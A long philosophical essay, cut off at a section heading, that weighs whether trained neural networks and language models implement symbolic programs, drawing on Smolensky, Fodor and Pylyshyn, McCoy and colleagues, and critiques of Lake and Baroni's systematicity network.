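Smolensky compares symbolic models to Newtonian mechanics and network models to quantum mechanics. Newton's laws predict the path of a billiard ball so well that quantum theory is unnecessary, but they fail for electrons. Quantum theory covers both cases and explains why Newton's laws work where they do. A theory of networks should likewise explain when and why symbolic rules are a good approximation.

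He contrasts this with the levels of an ordinary computer. A compiler translates a program exactly into machine instructions, so anyone who wants to predict the program's output can ignore the instructions and the electronics. In general, prediction never requires going below the highest level at which an exact description exists. Symbolic theorists disregard the hardware because they believe an exact description exists at the level of concepts, but if none does, they need to consider the network's units to make exact predictions.

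His main example is a network he built with Mary Riley to answer questions about a simple electric circuit, such as how the voltages change when a resistance increases. Suppose the circuit has a battery and two resistors in series, and the second resistance increases. The total resistance rises, so the current falls. By Ohm's law, the voltage across the first resistor is current times resistance, so that voltage falls too. The two voltages must add up to the battery's voltage, so the second one rises. A symbolic program would apply these laws one after another.

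The network has two sets of units. The first represents whether the current, each voltage and each resistance in the circuit has gone up, gone down or stayed the same. Each unit in the second set is called a knowledge atom and stands for a combination of changes that the laws of circuits allow, such as "resistance the same, current down, voltage down". Connections run both ways between an atom and the units in the first set that represent its combination. Each connection is a soft constraint, which means that the others can outweigh it. The question fixes some of the units in the first set, and the remaining units then update hundreds of times, with randomness that decreases over time. The updates tend towards states with high harmony, a measure of how well a state satisfies all the constraints together.

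Given a well-posed question and unlimited time, this network provably reaches the right answer, even though Ohm's law is not written anywhere in it. Its intermediate steps also resemble those of a symbolic program. Hundreds of small updates add up to a few larger steps, such as settling which way the current has changed, and these occur in essentially the same order as a symbolic program's conclusions.

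Under other conditions the resemblance breaks down. With too little time, the network may settle on a state that violates Ohm's law. If the question contains contradictory information, from which a strict logical system could deduce anything, the network settles on a state that satisfies as many of the laws as possible. If the question contains too little information, the network still gives one of the answers compatible with that information. Smolensky writes that outside the Newtonian domain one sees that "it's really been a quantum system all along".

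He and Riley built the knowledge of circuits into the connections by hand. The example therefore shows that soft constraints can produce rule-governed behaviour in ideal conditions, but not that training leads to such networks.

Not every symbolic description of a network becomes exact in ideal conditions. Smolensky describes another network with 40 units for features of rooms, with connections based on how people described rooms they imagined. Given that a room has a ceiling and an oven, it infers a coffee cup and no fireplace. It has no unit for "kitchen" or "bathroom", but a typical bathroom is a peak of harmony, and near that peak the network behaves as if it had a stored description of bathrooms with default values. He calls such descriptions informal, perhaps "merely metaphorical". He names no conditions that would make the stored description exact, whereas Ohm's law becomes exact in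 the circuit under ideal conditions.

### What "in the limit" means

Language models contain a mechanism for which one can calculate the approach to a symbolic operation. Attention allows the computation at one position in a text to draw on information from other positions. It gives each position a score and turns the scores into weights with a function called softmax. The weight of item i is

e^(sᵢ) / (e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + … + e^(sₙ)),

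where s₁ to sₙ are the scores. With two items and scores of 2 and 0, the weights are about 0.88 and 0.12. If the first item holds the number 10 and the second holds 20, attention returns their weighted average, 11.2. A symbolic lookup of the first item would return 10.

Multiplying both scores by five gives 10 and 0. The weights become about 0.99995 and 0.00005, and the result is about 10.0005. For a gap d between the two original scores and a multiplier β, the first weight is 1/(1 + e^(−βd)). Soft attention is a lookup in the limit because a large enough multiplier brings this weight as close to 1 as we like, though no finite multiplier makes it exactly 1. In this example, a multiplier of 7 brings it within one millionth.

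The same formula applies to the circuit network. Once the network has settled, the probability of each state is the softmax of its harmony divided by a "temperature", which sets the amount of randomness. If there are only two states, with harmonies 2 and 0, the state with harmony 2 has a probability of 0.88 at temperature 1 and 0.99995 at temperature 0.2. Richard Golden, in a commentary printed with Smolensky's article, similarly describes logic as the special case of probability theory in which every degree of belief is either 0 or 1, rather than anywhere in between.

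How close a network comes to the limit depends on its input. If the scores are 2 and 1.9, multiplying them by five gives the first item a weight of only 0.62, and if they are equal, no multiplier separates them. The number of items also matters. If the right item scores 10 and 10,000 others each score 0, the right item gets a weight of only 0.69. The same attention mechanism can therefore closely approximate a symbolic lookup in a short text but not in a long one.

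### Which limit

McCoy and colleagues defend limitivism for trained networks but don't commit to a particular limit. They list five candidates: unlimited training, unlimited computation (such as through network size), unlimited numerical precision, soft choices that harden into discrete ones, and noise that falls to zero. The softmax calculation is an example of a soft choice, and they cite William Merrill's 2019 work for the hardening of such choices. The falling temperature of the circuit network is an example of noise that falls to zero.

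These limits can differ. If there is always one right answer, more training hardens the choice. A common measure of error is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right answer. This error is 0.127 for a probability of 0.88 and 0.00005 for 0.99995, so training keeps widening the gap between the scores, though with ever smaller gains. But language models also use softmax to predict the next word. If the next word in a certain context is "cats" 88% of the time and "dogs" 12% of the time, the best prediction gives them probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12, and unlimited training leads to that prediction rather than to a rule that always picks "cats".

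Greater precision can even make a symbolic description less accurate. A common 16-bit format stores numbers around 10 in steps of about 0.008, so it rounds 10.0005 to exactly 10 and the lookup becomes perfect. Higher precision would preserve the other item's small contribution. But it may also help the symbolic description by letting one vector keep more symbols distinct. Similarly, a larger network has more room both to represent a rule accurately and to memorize exceptions to it.

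The claim that networks approach symbol systems "in the limit" is incomplete until someone names the quantity that changes and shows that a network gets closer to a particular program as that quantity changes. Smolensky did this for the circuit. For language models, McCoy and colleagues support the view with experiments in which symbolic replacements for a network's vectors work almost as well as the originals, and in one case better. These results are evidence that the networks are approximately symbolic, but they do not show which limit the networks are near.

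### Symbols in the problem or in the process

Eliminativists can accept every step of Smolensky's argument and draw a harsher conclusion. Their best-known example is Rumelhart and McClelland's network for the past tense of English verbs. Children often say "went" at first, then "goed", and later "went" again. The traditional explanation is that they learn a rule, "add -ed", which for a time overrides what they knew. In the network's account, as Smolensky explains it, a young child knows few verbs, most of them irregular, and the connections reliably produce "went". The child then learns many regular verbs, which strengthen connections that favour "-ed". These overwhelm the old connections until practice builds new ones that cancel the ending after "go". No rule enters or leaves the system at any point, so eliminativists regard the rule as only a loose summary of the behaviour.

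Smolensky rejects this as "a naive form of eliminative reductionism". He argues that successful lower-level theories usually enrich the higher-level ones and explain where those succeed and fail. The past-tense network is also a weak case for doing without linguistics, because its inputs were phonetic features adapted from linguists' analyses. For example, one of its units might stand for a rounded sound that comes after a front sound and before a back one. In their commentary, the computer scientists B. Chandrasekaran, Ashok Goel and Dean Allemang argue that if the network performs well, the choice of features deserves as much credit as the network.

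In the circuit example, symbolic rules roughly describe the process itself, including the order of its steps. Griffiths and colleagues instead use symbols only to describe the problem, and treat the network as approximating the solution. They base their argument on three abilities that researchers used to take as signs of symbol processing: combining familiar parts, producing new structures, and learning from few examples. Networks now have all three to a considerable degree. About 67% of the sentences generated by GPT-2, an early large language model, had a syntactic structure that no sentence in its training data shared.

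People do not consistently reason as a symbolic model would. World knowledge biases both people's and language models' judgements of whether an argument is logically valid. In some experiments on learning and combining rules, networks trained on many related tasks matched the variety of people's answers better than purely symbolic models did. Griffiths and colleagues conclude that networks are likely to give a more precise account of the process than symbolic models, for people as well as machines.

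This undermines the inference from an ability to a symbolic mechanism, but it doesn't show that the mechanism lacks symbols. A network that starts without symbols might acquire them in training, and Griffiths and colleagues call for research inside networks to find out whether this happens. McCoy, who also contributed to that paper, and colleagues believe they have found such symbols and treat them as part of the process. For list reversal, Griffiths and colleagues need the program only to specify what a correctly reversed list is. Limitivism also claims that the network's vector approximately contains letter-position pairs, and that the later computation depends on them.

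### Computers are inexact too

Fodor and Pylyshyn point out that behaviour depends on the medium as well as the program, which is true of every physical computer. Stray radiation can flip bits in memory, but nobody concludes from this that computers don't implement programs. In their commentary on Smolensky, the philosophers Louise Antony and Joseph Levine add that calling a symbolic model approximately correct may mean only that it is an idealization, and that any physical version of it will have glitches.

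One possible reply is that the circuit network's errors, unlike a chip's flipped bits, don't come from a failed component. Every unit follows its equation exactly even when the network runs out of time and gives an answer that violates Ohm's law, so the theory of the units covers the errors as well as the correct answers.

But a symbolic rule can hold exactly in a system governed by numerical equations. For example, a unit might have an activation x between 0 and 1, hold the symbol A whenever x is above 0.5, and update x to 3x² − 2x³ at each step. An activation of 0.6 becomes 0.648, then 0.716, and keeps rising towards 1. Every activation above 0.5 stays above it, so the rule "A stays A" holds without exception. Logic gates in digital chips similarly push voltages back towards one of two standard levels. Without such correction, small errors accumulate. In a chain of ten lookups that each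 give the right item a weight of 0.88, only 28% of the final result comes from the right source, compared with 99.95% when each weight is 0.99995.

Now suppose that the next activation is x² instead. An activation of 0.6 becomes 0.36, which no longer counts as A, while 0.9 becomes 0.81, which still does. Both starting activations count as A but lead to different results, so no exact rule about what follows can mention only A, even though the equation is as precise as before. Whether exact laws hold between symbols therefore depends on the particular equations, so Smolensky's third step doesn't follow from the first two.

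This also helps answer an objection from Eric Dietrich and Chris Fields. They argue that anyone who knows the exact equations and which patterns correspond to which concepts can calculate the behaviour of the concepts as precisely as they like. They say Smolensky has turned a practical difficulty into a principle. He does move quickly from the claim that such calculations are usually approximate to the claim that no exact laws exist. But being able to calculate what happens to A is not the same as having a law about A. In the second example, anyone can work out whether A will survive, but only by using x. The test is whether two network states that correspond to the same program state can lead to network states that correspond to different program states. Chalmers's definition of implementation rules this out, and researchers can check whether it happens in any given network.

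Dietrich and Fields also ask why the approximations should stop at the units. If symbols only approximate units, units may only approximate neurons, and neurons may only approximate biochemistry. This is a fair question about the brain, and Smolensky allows that network models might match the brain only roughly. But his argument is stronger for language models than for the minds it was about, because an artificial network consists of its equations and, apart from rounding, no more exact level lies beneath them.

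### Finer symbols

A symbolic rule may fail only because it uses the wrong symbols. William Bechtel suggests in his commentary that Smolensky's claim should apply only to current symbolic theories, because work on networks could lead to better ones. The squaring unit shows how this might happen. Starting from 0.9, its activation goes to 0.81, to 0.66 and then to 0.43, so it holds A for two more steps and then loses it. If we replace A with the symbols "A for two more steps", "A for one more step" and "A for the last time", a simple countdown predicts the unit exactly from there.

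Smolensky protects his argument from such repairs by restricting it to symbols that stand for the concepts people consciously use to think about a task, which are roughly the meanings of words. Antony and Levine object that symbolic theories have never been limited to such symbols. Phonologists, for example, analyze words into speech sounds, and sounds into smaller elements that few speakers could name, and they apply rules to them. The six steps do not exclude an exact program with symbols of that kind.

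For a trained network, the argument counts against programs with familiar symbols such as words, names and grammatical roles. A defender of implementationalism can reply by proposing a program that uses finer-grained symbols. But the finer the symbols, the more the program resembles the network's own arithmetic, until it has a separate symbol for every activation value and no longer simplifies anything.

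### Approximate laws as explanations

Carol Cleland doubts the last step of the argument for a different reason. Even if concepts are only patterns of units, the right explanation may not be in terms of the units. She borrows Hilary Putnam's example of a cubical peg, 15/16 of an inch wide, that passes through a square hole one inch wide but not through a round hole one inch across. The peg and the board consist of particles, but a list of the particles' movements would not explain this. The peg does not pass through the round hole because both objects are rigid and the diagonal of the peg's face, about 1.33 inches, is wider than the hole.

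Ohm's law explains the circuit network's correct answers in much the same way. It applies to any network that solves the problem, whatever its units do, and a record of several hundred updates would obscure this. But Ohm's law cannot explain which wrong answer the network gives when it has too little time. Smolensky could accept both points. He wants scientists to keep stating higher-level laws, and says that even if a speaker's knowledge of a language is a mass of connection strengths, the science of language should not be a mass of connection strengths. But he also says that accurate explanations of intuitive behaviour require going down to the units. Exact prediction does require this, but an explanation can be good without being exact.

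Antony and Levine argue that Newtonian mechanics is a poor comparison, because a symbolic theory claims that structured representations really exist and cause behaviour. If the network contains no such structures, the theory can be right only about which outputs follow which inputs, and its account of why they do is "fantasy". If the structures are there and govern the processing, the network implements the theory. This is Fodor and Pylyshyn's dilemma again, and it assumes that structure either governs the processing or doesn't. But something can play a causal role to a degree. In the circuit network, the commitments come in nearly the same order as a program's steps, so the symbolic account is right about more than inputs and outputs. The various patterns for coffee would also have many of the effects of a single symbol, because later processing responds to what they have in common.

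### Competence and performance

Linguists have long had a way to keep exact rules when people's behaviour doesn't fully match them. Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, a speaker's knowledge of the language, from performance, what the speaker does with that knowledge under limits of memory and attention. When people fail to follow a sentence that nests one clause inside another inside a third, linguists attribute the failure to limited memory and leave the grammar unchanged. A defender of symbolic programs can treat a network's errors the same way.

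People don't always make this allowance for networks. In his commentary, the linguist Robert Freidin discusses PARSNIP, a network that could reproduce sentences with one clause embedded in the middle of another but failed when there were two embedded clauses. Because the rules of English grammar make no such distinction, Freidin concludes that the network had not learnt a grammar. But people also struggle with two embedded clauses, so by that standard they don't have a grammar either. Griffiths and colleagues suggest that memory limits may excuse at least some of the failures of modern networks on long inputs, as they do for people.

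Smolensky also distinguishes competence from performance, but in a different way. On the traditional view, a system of rules is one working part of the mind, and other parts interfere with it. In the circuit network, no part contains the rules. Ohm's law describes the states in which the network ends up under ideal conditions, and the equations for the units describe how it gets there. Chandrasekaran and his co-authors prefer to define competence as the information that a process needs at its input, at its output and along the way. On this definition, networks and symbolic algorithms are two ways of realizing the same competence, though they may differ in the details of performance. Lawrence Hunter objects that describing symbolic theories as theories of competence implies that they predict behaviour wrongly. He also complains that Smolensky has not shown that networks predict it better.

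If defenders of a symbolic program can attribute any error to performance after the fact, no error can count against the program. They should have to say which limit causes an error, and relaxing that limit should then remove it. The circuit network's errors under time pressure meet this standard because they disappear with unlimited time, as someone who believed that the network contained Ohm's law would predict. Its answers to contradictory questions are harder to explain this way. More time does not help, because no answer satisfies all the laws, but the network still settles on one that satisfies as many as possible. A symbolic program could do the same if someone added a procedure for weighing the laws against one another, whereas the network already does it through the same constraints that produce its correct answers.

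## When a network is more than an implementation

If a symbolic program has a procedure for weighing laws against one another, the circuit network may merely implement that program, unless the network's lower-level details help explain its behaviour in ways the program does not.

People who think a trained network is more than an implementation of a symbolic program have given at least five reasons: the network doesn't match the program exactly, its departures from the program follow their own laws, the parts of the symbols have no causal role, the network can do things the program can't, and studying the network changes the symbolic theory. Each of these is also true of some machine that nobody would call more than an implementation.

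### An inexact match

McCoy and colleagues made 31 kinds of edits to the internal vectors of GPT-OSS, an openly released language model from OpenAI. On average, the output changed as their symbolic description predicted about 90% of the time. They take the failed predictions as a sign that the model treats its internal symbols only approximately as a true symbol system would. But stray radiation could make a chip deviate from its program just as often, and an engineer would then shield the chip and still use the program to explain what it does.

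We therefore can't learn much from the size of the gap between a network and a symbolic program. Suppose two machines each follow the rules of addition on 900 problems out of 1,000. One fails at random, while the other fails on exactly the 100 problems that require carrying a digit into the hundreds. Their scores are the same, but only the second machine's errors have a pattern that needs explaining.

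A score of this kind also combines the network's departures from the program with the researcher's mistakes. To change the last letter of a list, McCoy and colleagues subtract their estimate of the vector for "Z in third place" and add their estimate for another letter. If the estimates are slightly off, some edits will fail even in a network that follows the program perfectly.

Even a perfect match between a network and a symbol system would not prove that the network is merely an implementation. McCoy and colleagues think such a network could still differ in important ways from a conventional computer running the same system, for example in how it learns.

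### Departures that follow a law

A more promising condition is that the departures are lawful and can be explained only with lower-level variables, but a pocket calculator meets this condition too. If a calculator keeps eight decimal places, 1 ÷ 3 gives 0.33333333, and multiplying that by 3 gives 0.99999999 instead of 1. The error is the same every time, and it depends on the number of digits the machine stores, which does not appear in the laws of arithmetic.

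The calculator doesn't quite implement ordinary arithmetic, but it does implement a slightly longer symbolic program, which performs arithmetic on strings of digits and drops whatever comes after the eighth decimal place. Because that program predicts the calculator's error exactly, the error doesn't show that the calculator goes beyond symbolic computation. To count as more than an implementation, a network must depart from the program it is said to implement in ways that no comparably simple symbolic program predicts.

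Soft attention is a plausible example of a network doing more than implementing a symbolic program. When attention is split between two items, the weight of the higher-scoring one can take any value between 0.5 and 1, depending on the gap between their scores. A program that divides this range into 25 equal steps can predict the weight to within 0.01. If an answer depends on three such weights, a table covering every combination has 25³ = 15,625 entries, whereas the formula for the weights fits on one line. A better program might improve on the table, so anyone who claims that the continuous weights are needed has to compare them with the best symbolic program available.

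Even this stricter condition is too broad. A chip that makes more errors as it heats up would meet it, because the error rate rises smoothly with temperature and no program whose symbols stand for letters or numbers predicts that rise. But the temperature carries no information about the task. It explains when the chip fails and plays no part in how the chip reaches a correct answer. In soft attention, by contrast, the same scores determine both which item the network retrieves and how much of the other item is mixed in. Whether the same quantities produce both the correct answers and the errors seems to matter more than whether the errors are lawful.

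### Constituents without effects of their own

Fodor and Pylyshyn required the parts of a symbolic structure to cause behaviour. A network that behaved systematically, but whose parts had no effects of their own, would not be a Classical system and so would escape their dilemma. Having structured representations was not enough to escape it. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, observe that connectionists had made many attempts to build such representations, so structure could not be the main point of disagreement. The debate turned to how a structured representation contains its parts.

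Smolensky proposed the tensor product representation, which multiplies the vector for each element by a vector for its position and adds up the results. In a toy version, let the number 5 stand for dogs and 2 for cats, and let (1, 1) stand for the subject position and (1, −1) for the object position. Leaving out the verb, "dogs chase cats" becomes

5 × (1, 1) + 2 × (1, −1) = (7, 3),

and "cats chase dogs" becomes

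2 × (1, 1) + 5 × (1, −1) = (7, −3).

Half the sum of the two activations always gives the subject, and half their difference gives the object. The vector therefore preserves the whole structure, even though neither activation is 5 or 2.

In *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity*, Fodor and McLaughlin (1991, first published 1990) deny that such a vector has constituents in the sense that matters. A Classical expression cannot occur unless its constituents occur too. Writing "A&B" on a tape, for example, involves writing "A". But the vector (7, 3) can occur in a network without the vectors for "dogs as subject" and "cats as object" occurring anywhere. They argue that whatever does not occur cannot cause anything, so these constituents cannot explain why the network treats related sentences alike. The toy vector illustrates the worry, because (7, 3) also equals 7 × (1, 0) + 3 × (0,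 1), and nothing in the two activations determines which decomposition is the real one.

Their other objection is that if systematicity is a law of thought, a theory must explain why minds have to be systematic, not just show that a network can be. A network can be wired to handle both "dogs chase cats" and "cats chase dogs", but it could also be wired to handle only one. Hadley noted that if this argument defeats Smolensky's network, it is doubtful whether any other connectionist system of the time would do better. Russin and colleagues report that he later objected that the demand is too strong, because someone could program a Classical system to be unsystematic as well.

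In a 1995 reply, Smolensky accepted that the activations do the causing, but held that what they achieve cannot be explained without the constituents.

In *Compositionality* (1990), the philosopher Tim van Gelder calls a representation concatenative if its constituents literally occur in it, as letters occur in a word. He calls it functionally compositional if there are reliable, general procedures for building it from its constituents and for recovering them. One of his examples is Gödel numbering, which turns a sequence into a single number. If 3 stands for dogs and 1 for cats, "dogs, cats" becomes 2³ × 3¹ = 24, and "cats, dogs" becomes 2¹ × 3³ = 54. Factorizing 24 recovers the sequence, but the number has no part that means dogs. Classical systems are concatenative, and van Gelder thought that connectionist systems could be functionally compositional without being concatenative.

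In *Syntactic Transformations on Distributed Representations* (1990), David Chalmers argues that a network which packs constituents into a vector and unpacks them whenever it needs them still only implements a symbolic theory. To go beyond implementation, it would have to work on the packed vector directly.

He tested this on sentences made from five names and five verbs, which give 125 active sentences, such as "John love Michael", and 125 passive ones, such as "Michael is love by John". A network designed by Jordan Pollack learnt to compress three vectors of 13 numbers each into a single vector of 13 numbers, and to reconstruct the original three from it. Because the compressed vector was the same length as each original, it could serve as an input to the next round of compression, so the network could encode a whole sentence as a tree. A second network then learnt to turn the 13 numbers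 for an active sentence directly into the 13 numbers for its passive, without ever extracting "John" or "Michael".

Chalmers trained the second network on some of the pairs and tested it on others. It transformed the held-out sentences correctly when the compressing network had already learnt to encode them, but did less well when the sentences were new to both networks. The second network did generalize, but only narrowly. Robert Hadley reviewed six networks in 1994, including this one, and found no clear case of a network that generalized words to grammatical positions they had not occupied in training. Some of the training sets probably contained every word in every position.

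The toy vectors show how a transformation can act on a sentence's structure without first extracting its parts. To swap subject and object in (7, 3), a network only has to change the sign of the second activation. The result, (7, −3), stands for "cats chase dogs", and the same operation works for any other pair of animals.

But ordinary machines do this too. Some stereo formats store the sum and the difference of the left and right channels, and a player can swap the channels by changing the sign of the difference. It never recovers either channel before the swap, yet this is only an efficient way of swapping them. *Connectionism and the language of thought* argues that the symbolic theory of thought does not depend on whether its expressions are concatenative, because concatenation is a matter of implementation. On that view, networks like Smolensky's are new and interesting versions of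 the symbolic theory. *Connectionist Languages of Thought* also holds that Fodor and Pylyshyn's conclusion survives the counterexamples from Smolensky, van Gelder and Chalmers, though it concedes that their argument for it fails.

The disagreement about causes is partly about the word "cause". Replacing the 5 with a 4 in "dogs chase cats" changes the vector from (7, 3) to (6, 2), and the network's later output changes exactly as it should for a different subject. The subject is a cause in the sense that intervening on it changes the output, although no single unit holds it. The edits to GPT-OSS show that constituents can be causes in this sense in a language model. If a cause has to be a separate physical item, the subject doesn't qualify, but neither do many of the variables in a compressed computer file.

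Which program the network implements is still an empirical question. A program that reads the subject, stores it, and then writes it in the object position goes through steps that the sign change skips. Chalmers's network therefore doesn't implement that program, though it may implement one that has "make passive" as a single step.

### Abilities that the program lacks

McCoy and colleagues mention two benefits that a symbol system might gain from running in a network. One is graceful degradation, where performance declines gradually as the system is damaged. The other is that the network can learn by gradient descent. A discrete rule either applies or doesn't, so it has no slope for gradient descent to follow.

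Neither benefit alone makes the network more than an implementation. A conventional computer can also tolerate damage without changing the program it runs, for example by running three copies and taking a majority vote. If each copy fails independently 10% of the time, at least two of the three fail only 2.8% of the time.

The weights of a deployed language model usually stay fixed while it answers questions. Its ability to learn by gradient descent therefore explains how it acquired its present procedure, just as the ability to rewrite a disk explains how a program got onto it, but not what the procedure does with a particular sentence. Why the network acquired this procedure rather than another is a separate question, and answering it does require the weights and the training.

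An ability has more weight if the network uses it to produce the behaviour under discussion. McCoy and colleagues describe systems in which one role can hold a numerical blend of several fillers, so that the subject might be 70% one word and 30% another. Fodor and Pylyshyn could reply that a symbolic program can attach probabilities to its symbols, but that is not equivalent to blending them. Suppose the fillers are the numbers 10 and 20, and the next step squares its input. A program that chooses between them with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 returns either 100 or 400, with an average of 190. A network that squares the blend returns (0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 20)² = 13² = 169, which is neither a possible output of the program nor its average, so an experimenter can distinguish the two.

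McCoy and colleagues suggest that such blending might let language models combine the rule-like side of language with its fuzzy, statistical side. They present this as a possibility to investigate and acknowledge that the departures from symbolic structure could be just noise.

Agreement about one ability also need not settle the larger dispute. Russin and colleagues relay an analogy from Chalmers about behaviourists, who explained behaviour by learnt associations between stimuli and responses. Cognitive psychologists accept that some learning works this way. A behaviourist who concluded that cognitive psychology is therefore no real alternative to behaviourism would be ignoring everything else that cognitive psychology explains. Similarly, a network might implement a symbolic program for combining words and do something quite different when it recognizes a face.

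### Learning about the program from the network

The fifth condition concerns what researchers learn. *Multiple Realizability and the Rise of Deep Learning* (McGrath and Russin, 2024) argues that "not all implementation is 'mere'", because a network can implement a symbolic theory and still show that the theory needs revising.

McGrath and Russin argue that multiple realizability does not entitle psychologists to ignore brains and networks, as many have concluded it does. Multiple realizability is the idea that the same mental state could exist in different physical systems, such as a brain and a computer. If so, mental states are not identical with brain states. McGrath and Russin draw a comparison with chess, which people can play with carved pieces, coconuts or a computer. Someone who already knows the rules learns nothing about them from the shape of the pieces. But an observer trying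 to work out the rules would get a valuable clue from seeing that all the pieces in the front row look alike. Researchers who study the mind are in the observer's position, because nobody has given them the rules.

McGrath and Russin also accuse Fodor and Pylyshyn of switching between two senses of "implementation". In the strict sense, the program is fully specified in advance and each of its transitions must have a physical counterpart, so any divergence means the system is running a different program. In the loose sense, a network implements an idea such as compositional structure if something in the network fits the general description. Psychologists mostly use the loose sense because their theories leave so much unspecified. As McGrath and Russin read them, Fodor and Pylyshyn use the loose sense to classify networks as implementations, then use the strict sense to conclude that we can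 learn nothing about the program from networks.

The criticism is fair. If a theory says only that sentences have constituents, studying a network that fits the theory may still show which syntactic operations the network uses, what kind of compositionality it has, and whether it learned this from data or needed some bias in its design. McGrath and Russin also suggest, more radically, that attempts to explain intelligence without looking at implementations will fail because human-designed theories are too simple, but they call this speculative.

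An implementation can teach us something new and still be only an implementation. An engineer who has lost the source code of an old program may recover it by studying the chip that runs it, and may even discover that everyone had misremembered the program. The corrected program then explains the chip's behaviour completely. Smolensky called the corresponding view of networks revisionism, and on that view a network can still be a mere implementation of the revised theory. McGrath and Russin use "mere" to mean uninformative, whereas the dispute about trained networks is usually about whether the symbolic explanation is complete. They recognize that some theorists would call a divergent network a rival theory rather than an informative implementation, but they see no harm in using "implementation" more broadly.

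### What implementationalists should predict

Russin and colleagues accept that a language model could be implementing a classical symbolic system, but they object to the inference that it must be. Fodor and Pylyshyn treat systematic behaviour as a virtual guarantee of an underlying symbolic system. In 1993, Chalmers found a structural flaw in their argument that networks cannot be systematic. As Russin and colleagues explain it, the argument relies on basic features of networks that a network implementing a classical system also has. If the argument worked, it would show that even such a network cannot be systematic, which all parties reject.

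Defining a Classical system as anything that behaves systematically would guarantee the conclusion, but Russin and colleagues point out that it would also make the theory useless as an explanation. Systematic behaviour was supposed to be evidence of a hidden mechanism. Under this definition it would be part of what "Classical" means, so the theory would only redescribe the behaviour, which is what cognitive psychologists accused behaviourists of doing.

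One could also argue that systematic behaviour has very few possible mechanisms, so a successful network has probably found the symbolic one. Russin and colleagues reply that there may seem to be few mechanisms only because nobody has imagined the alternatives. Even if there are only a few, several could differ in interesting ways.

They want implementationalists to make predictions. Some already do, by building hybrid systems that combine networks with explicit symbolic components. If such components are necessary, networks without them should fail at tasks that require recombining familiar parts. Russin and colleagues think the results so far count against this prediction, though they don't rule out that hybrids will eventually prove better. For networks without built-in symbols, an implementationalist could predict that an internal symbol will have the same effects wherever it occurs,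 unlike Smolensky's family of patterns for coffee. Researchers could test this by examining the network's internals.

### Why a system has to be systematic

In *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026) reply that tests of behaviour don't answer the challenge. Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted an explanation of why no mind understands "Ann introduced Bill to Claire" but is baffled by "Bill introduced Claire to Ann". They never denied that a network could behave systematically. They recommended networks as implementations of symbolic systems, which would make no sense if networks could not produce systematic behaviour.

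Goodale and Mascarenhas illustrate the difference with a population of minds whose language has only four sentences: *aRa*, *aRb*, *bRa* and *bRb*. A list of the four produces perfect behaviour and is probably the most efficient way to store such a small language. But the list does not explain why every mind has all four sentences rather than only three. Analysing the sentences into two names and one relation does explain this, because anyone who has these parts and the rule for combining them has all four sentences. Good generalization is itself a fact about behaviour, so it does not answer the challenge, which is to give a theory on which the behaviour is no accident.

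They concede that a symbolic system need not be systematic, since one could write a rule that allows *a* only in the first position. But such a rule adds a restriction, so symbolic systems are systematic by default. Networks are not, and in their view connectionists have so far explained systematicity only by imposing strong constraints on the network's design, as Smolensky did with tensor products. *On being systematically connectionist* described the same impasse in the 1990s, reporting that no major defender of the classical view had conceded in print that connectionists had explained systematicity without a classical system.

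Goodale and Mascarenhas then argue that a well-known recent network fails even in its behaviour. In 2023, Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni claimed to have met the challenge by training a transformer on many small artificial languages. Each language had four words for coloured discs and three for operations on them. The network's input was a query followed by examples from a new language, and the query used one of the colour words in a combination that the examples did not include. Its weights did not change during the test, so it had to infer the language from the examples.

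Goodale and Mascarenhas examined the version of the network that Lake and Baroni had described as perfectly systematic. In the main test language, with its invented words replaced here by English ones, "thrice" repeats a colour three times, "surround" places one colour on both sides of another, and "after" reverses the order of the phrases around it. The query "red surround blue after blue thrice" should therefore give blue, blue, blue, red, blue, red. The network handled "blue surround blue after blue thrice" but often failed when the first word was "red".

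They tried this query with all 4,320 assignments of words to colours. The network gave the intended answer in 46% of cases, or 70% if one also accepts a different way of grouping the words. Shuffling the examples raised these figures to 64% and 86%, although the order of the examples should not matter. Of 100 randomly generated queries, the network answered 51 correctly under every assignment and 25 under none.

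The choice of colour mattered too. When yellow was missing from the combined examples, the network gave the intended answer to the "surround" query only 16% of the time, compared with 62% for green, even though changing the colour doesn't change the query's grammar.

The network had more trouble with new rules. It had been trained only on rules whose outputs contained two to eight discs, and it could not learn to repeat a colour nine times or to produce it just once. For rules outside this range, it could not even copy an answer that was already in the examples. When Goodale and Mascarenhas trained a new version without rules of length four, it could not reliably learn to repeat something four times, even though its training included lengths three and five. They doubt that people would have this difficulty, but nobody has tested people on the new queries.

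One might argue that people make mistakes too, so networks need only be as systematic as people are in practice. Goodale and Mascarenhas answer that imitating human errors is a different goal from explaining systematicity. They also note that Lake and Baroni presented this version of the network as a model of competence, without the biases they added to other versions to match people's answers.

These experiments are strong evidence against the claim that Lake and Baroni's network is perfectly systematic, but much weaker evidence about neural networks in general. The only evidence Goodale and Mascarenhas cite on large language models is GPT-4's score of 58% on the task, which comes from Lake and Baroni's own supplementary material. OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, and its score is little evidence about its successors.

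The argument about explanation does not depend on these results, but it supports less than Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted. In the example of the four sentences, the symbolic analysis explains a regularity across the population even if each mind stores only a list. The list has no constituents, so by Chalmers's definition it does not implement a program with separate variables for the names and the relation. So a symbolic theory can be indispensable even if no individual system implements it. This resembles the position of Griffiths and colleagues, who use symbols to describe the problem a system solves.

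A network can represent constituents and still not behave systematically. McCoy and colleagues discuss networks trained on sentences where "hedgehog" appeared only as the subject, which often made errors when the word appeared as the object. They suggest that a network might form compositional vectors only for combinations that appeared in its training. If they are right, explaining why a trained network is systematic requires describing how training adjusted its weights as well as what symbols it uses.

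### Which conditions earn "more than"

Whether a network matches a program exactly, whether its departures follow a law, and what it can do that the program can't are empirical questions. Whether the network ever takes a vector apart is also empirical. But once researchers know how the vector responds to every intervention, whether to call the subject of (7, 3) a real constituent is largely a verbal question. The argument about informative implementations is verbal in a similar way. Studying a network may well change a symbolic theory, and people can agree on this while disagreeing about whether the network "merely" implements the revised version.

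Lawful departures from the symbolic program and extra abilities make a good case when they have the same source, though no condition is enough by itself. The network's activations would have to explain departures that no comparably simple symbolic program predicts. The same activations would also have to produce the answers that the program gets right, which excludes the overheating chip. Finally, they would have to give the network an ability it uses in the task, such as computing with a blend of two words while a sentence is still ambiguous. An explanation that left out these activations would then miss part of how the network works, including when it succeeds.

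## Replacing a network's internal vectors with symbolic structures

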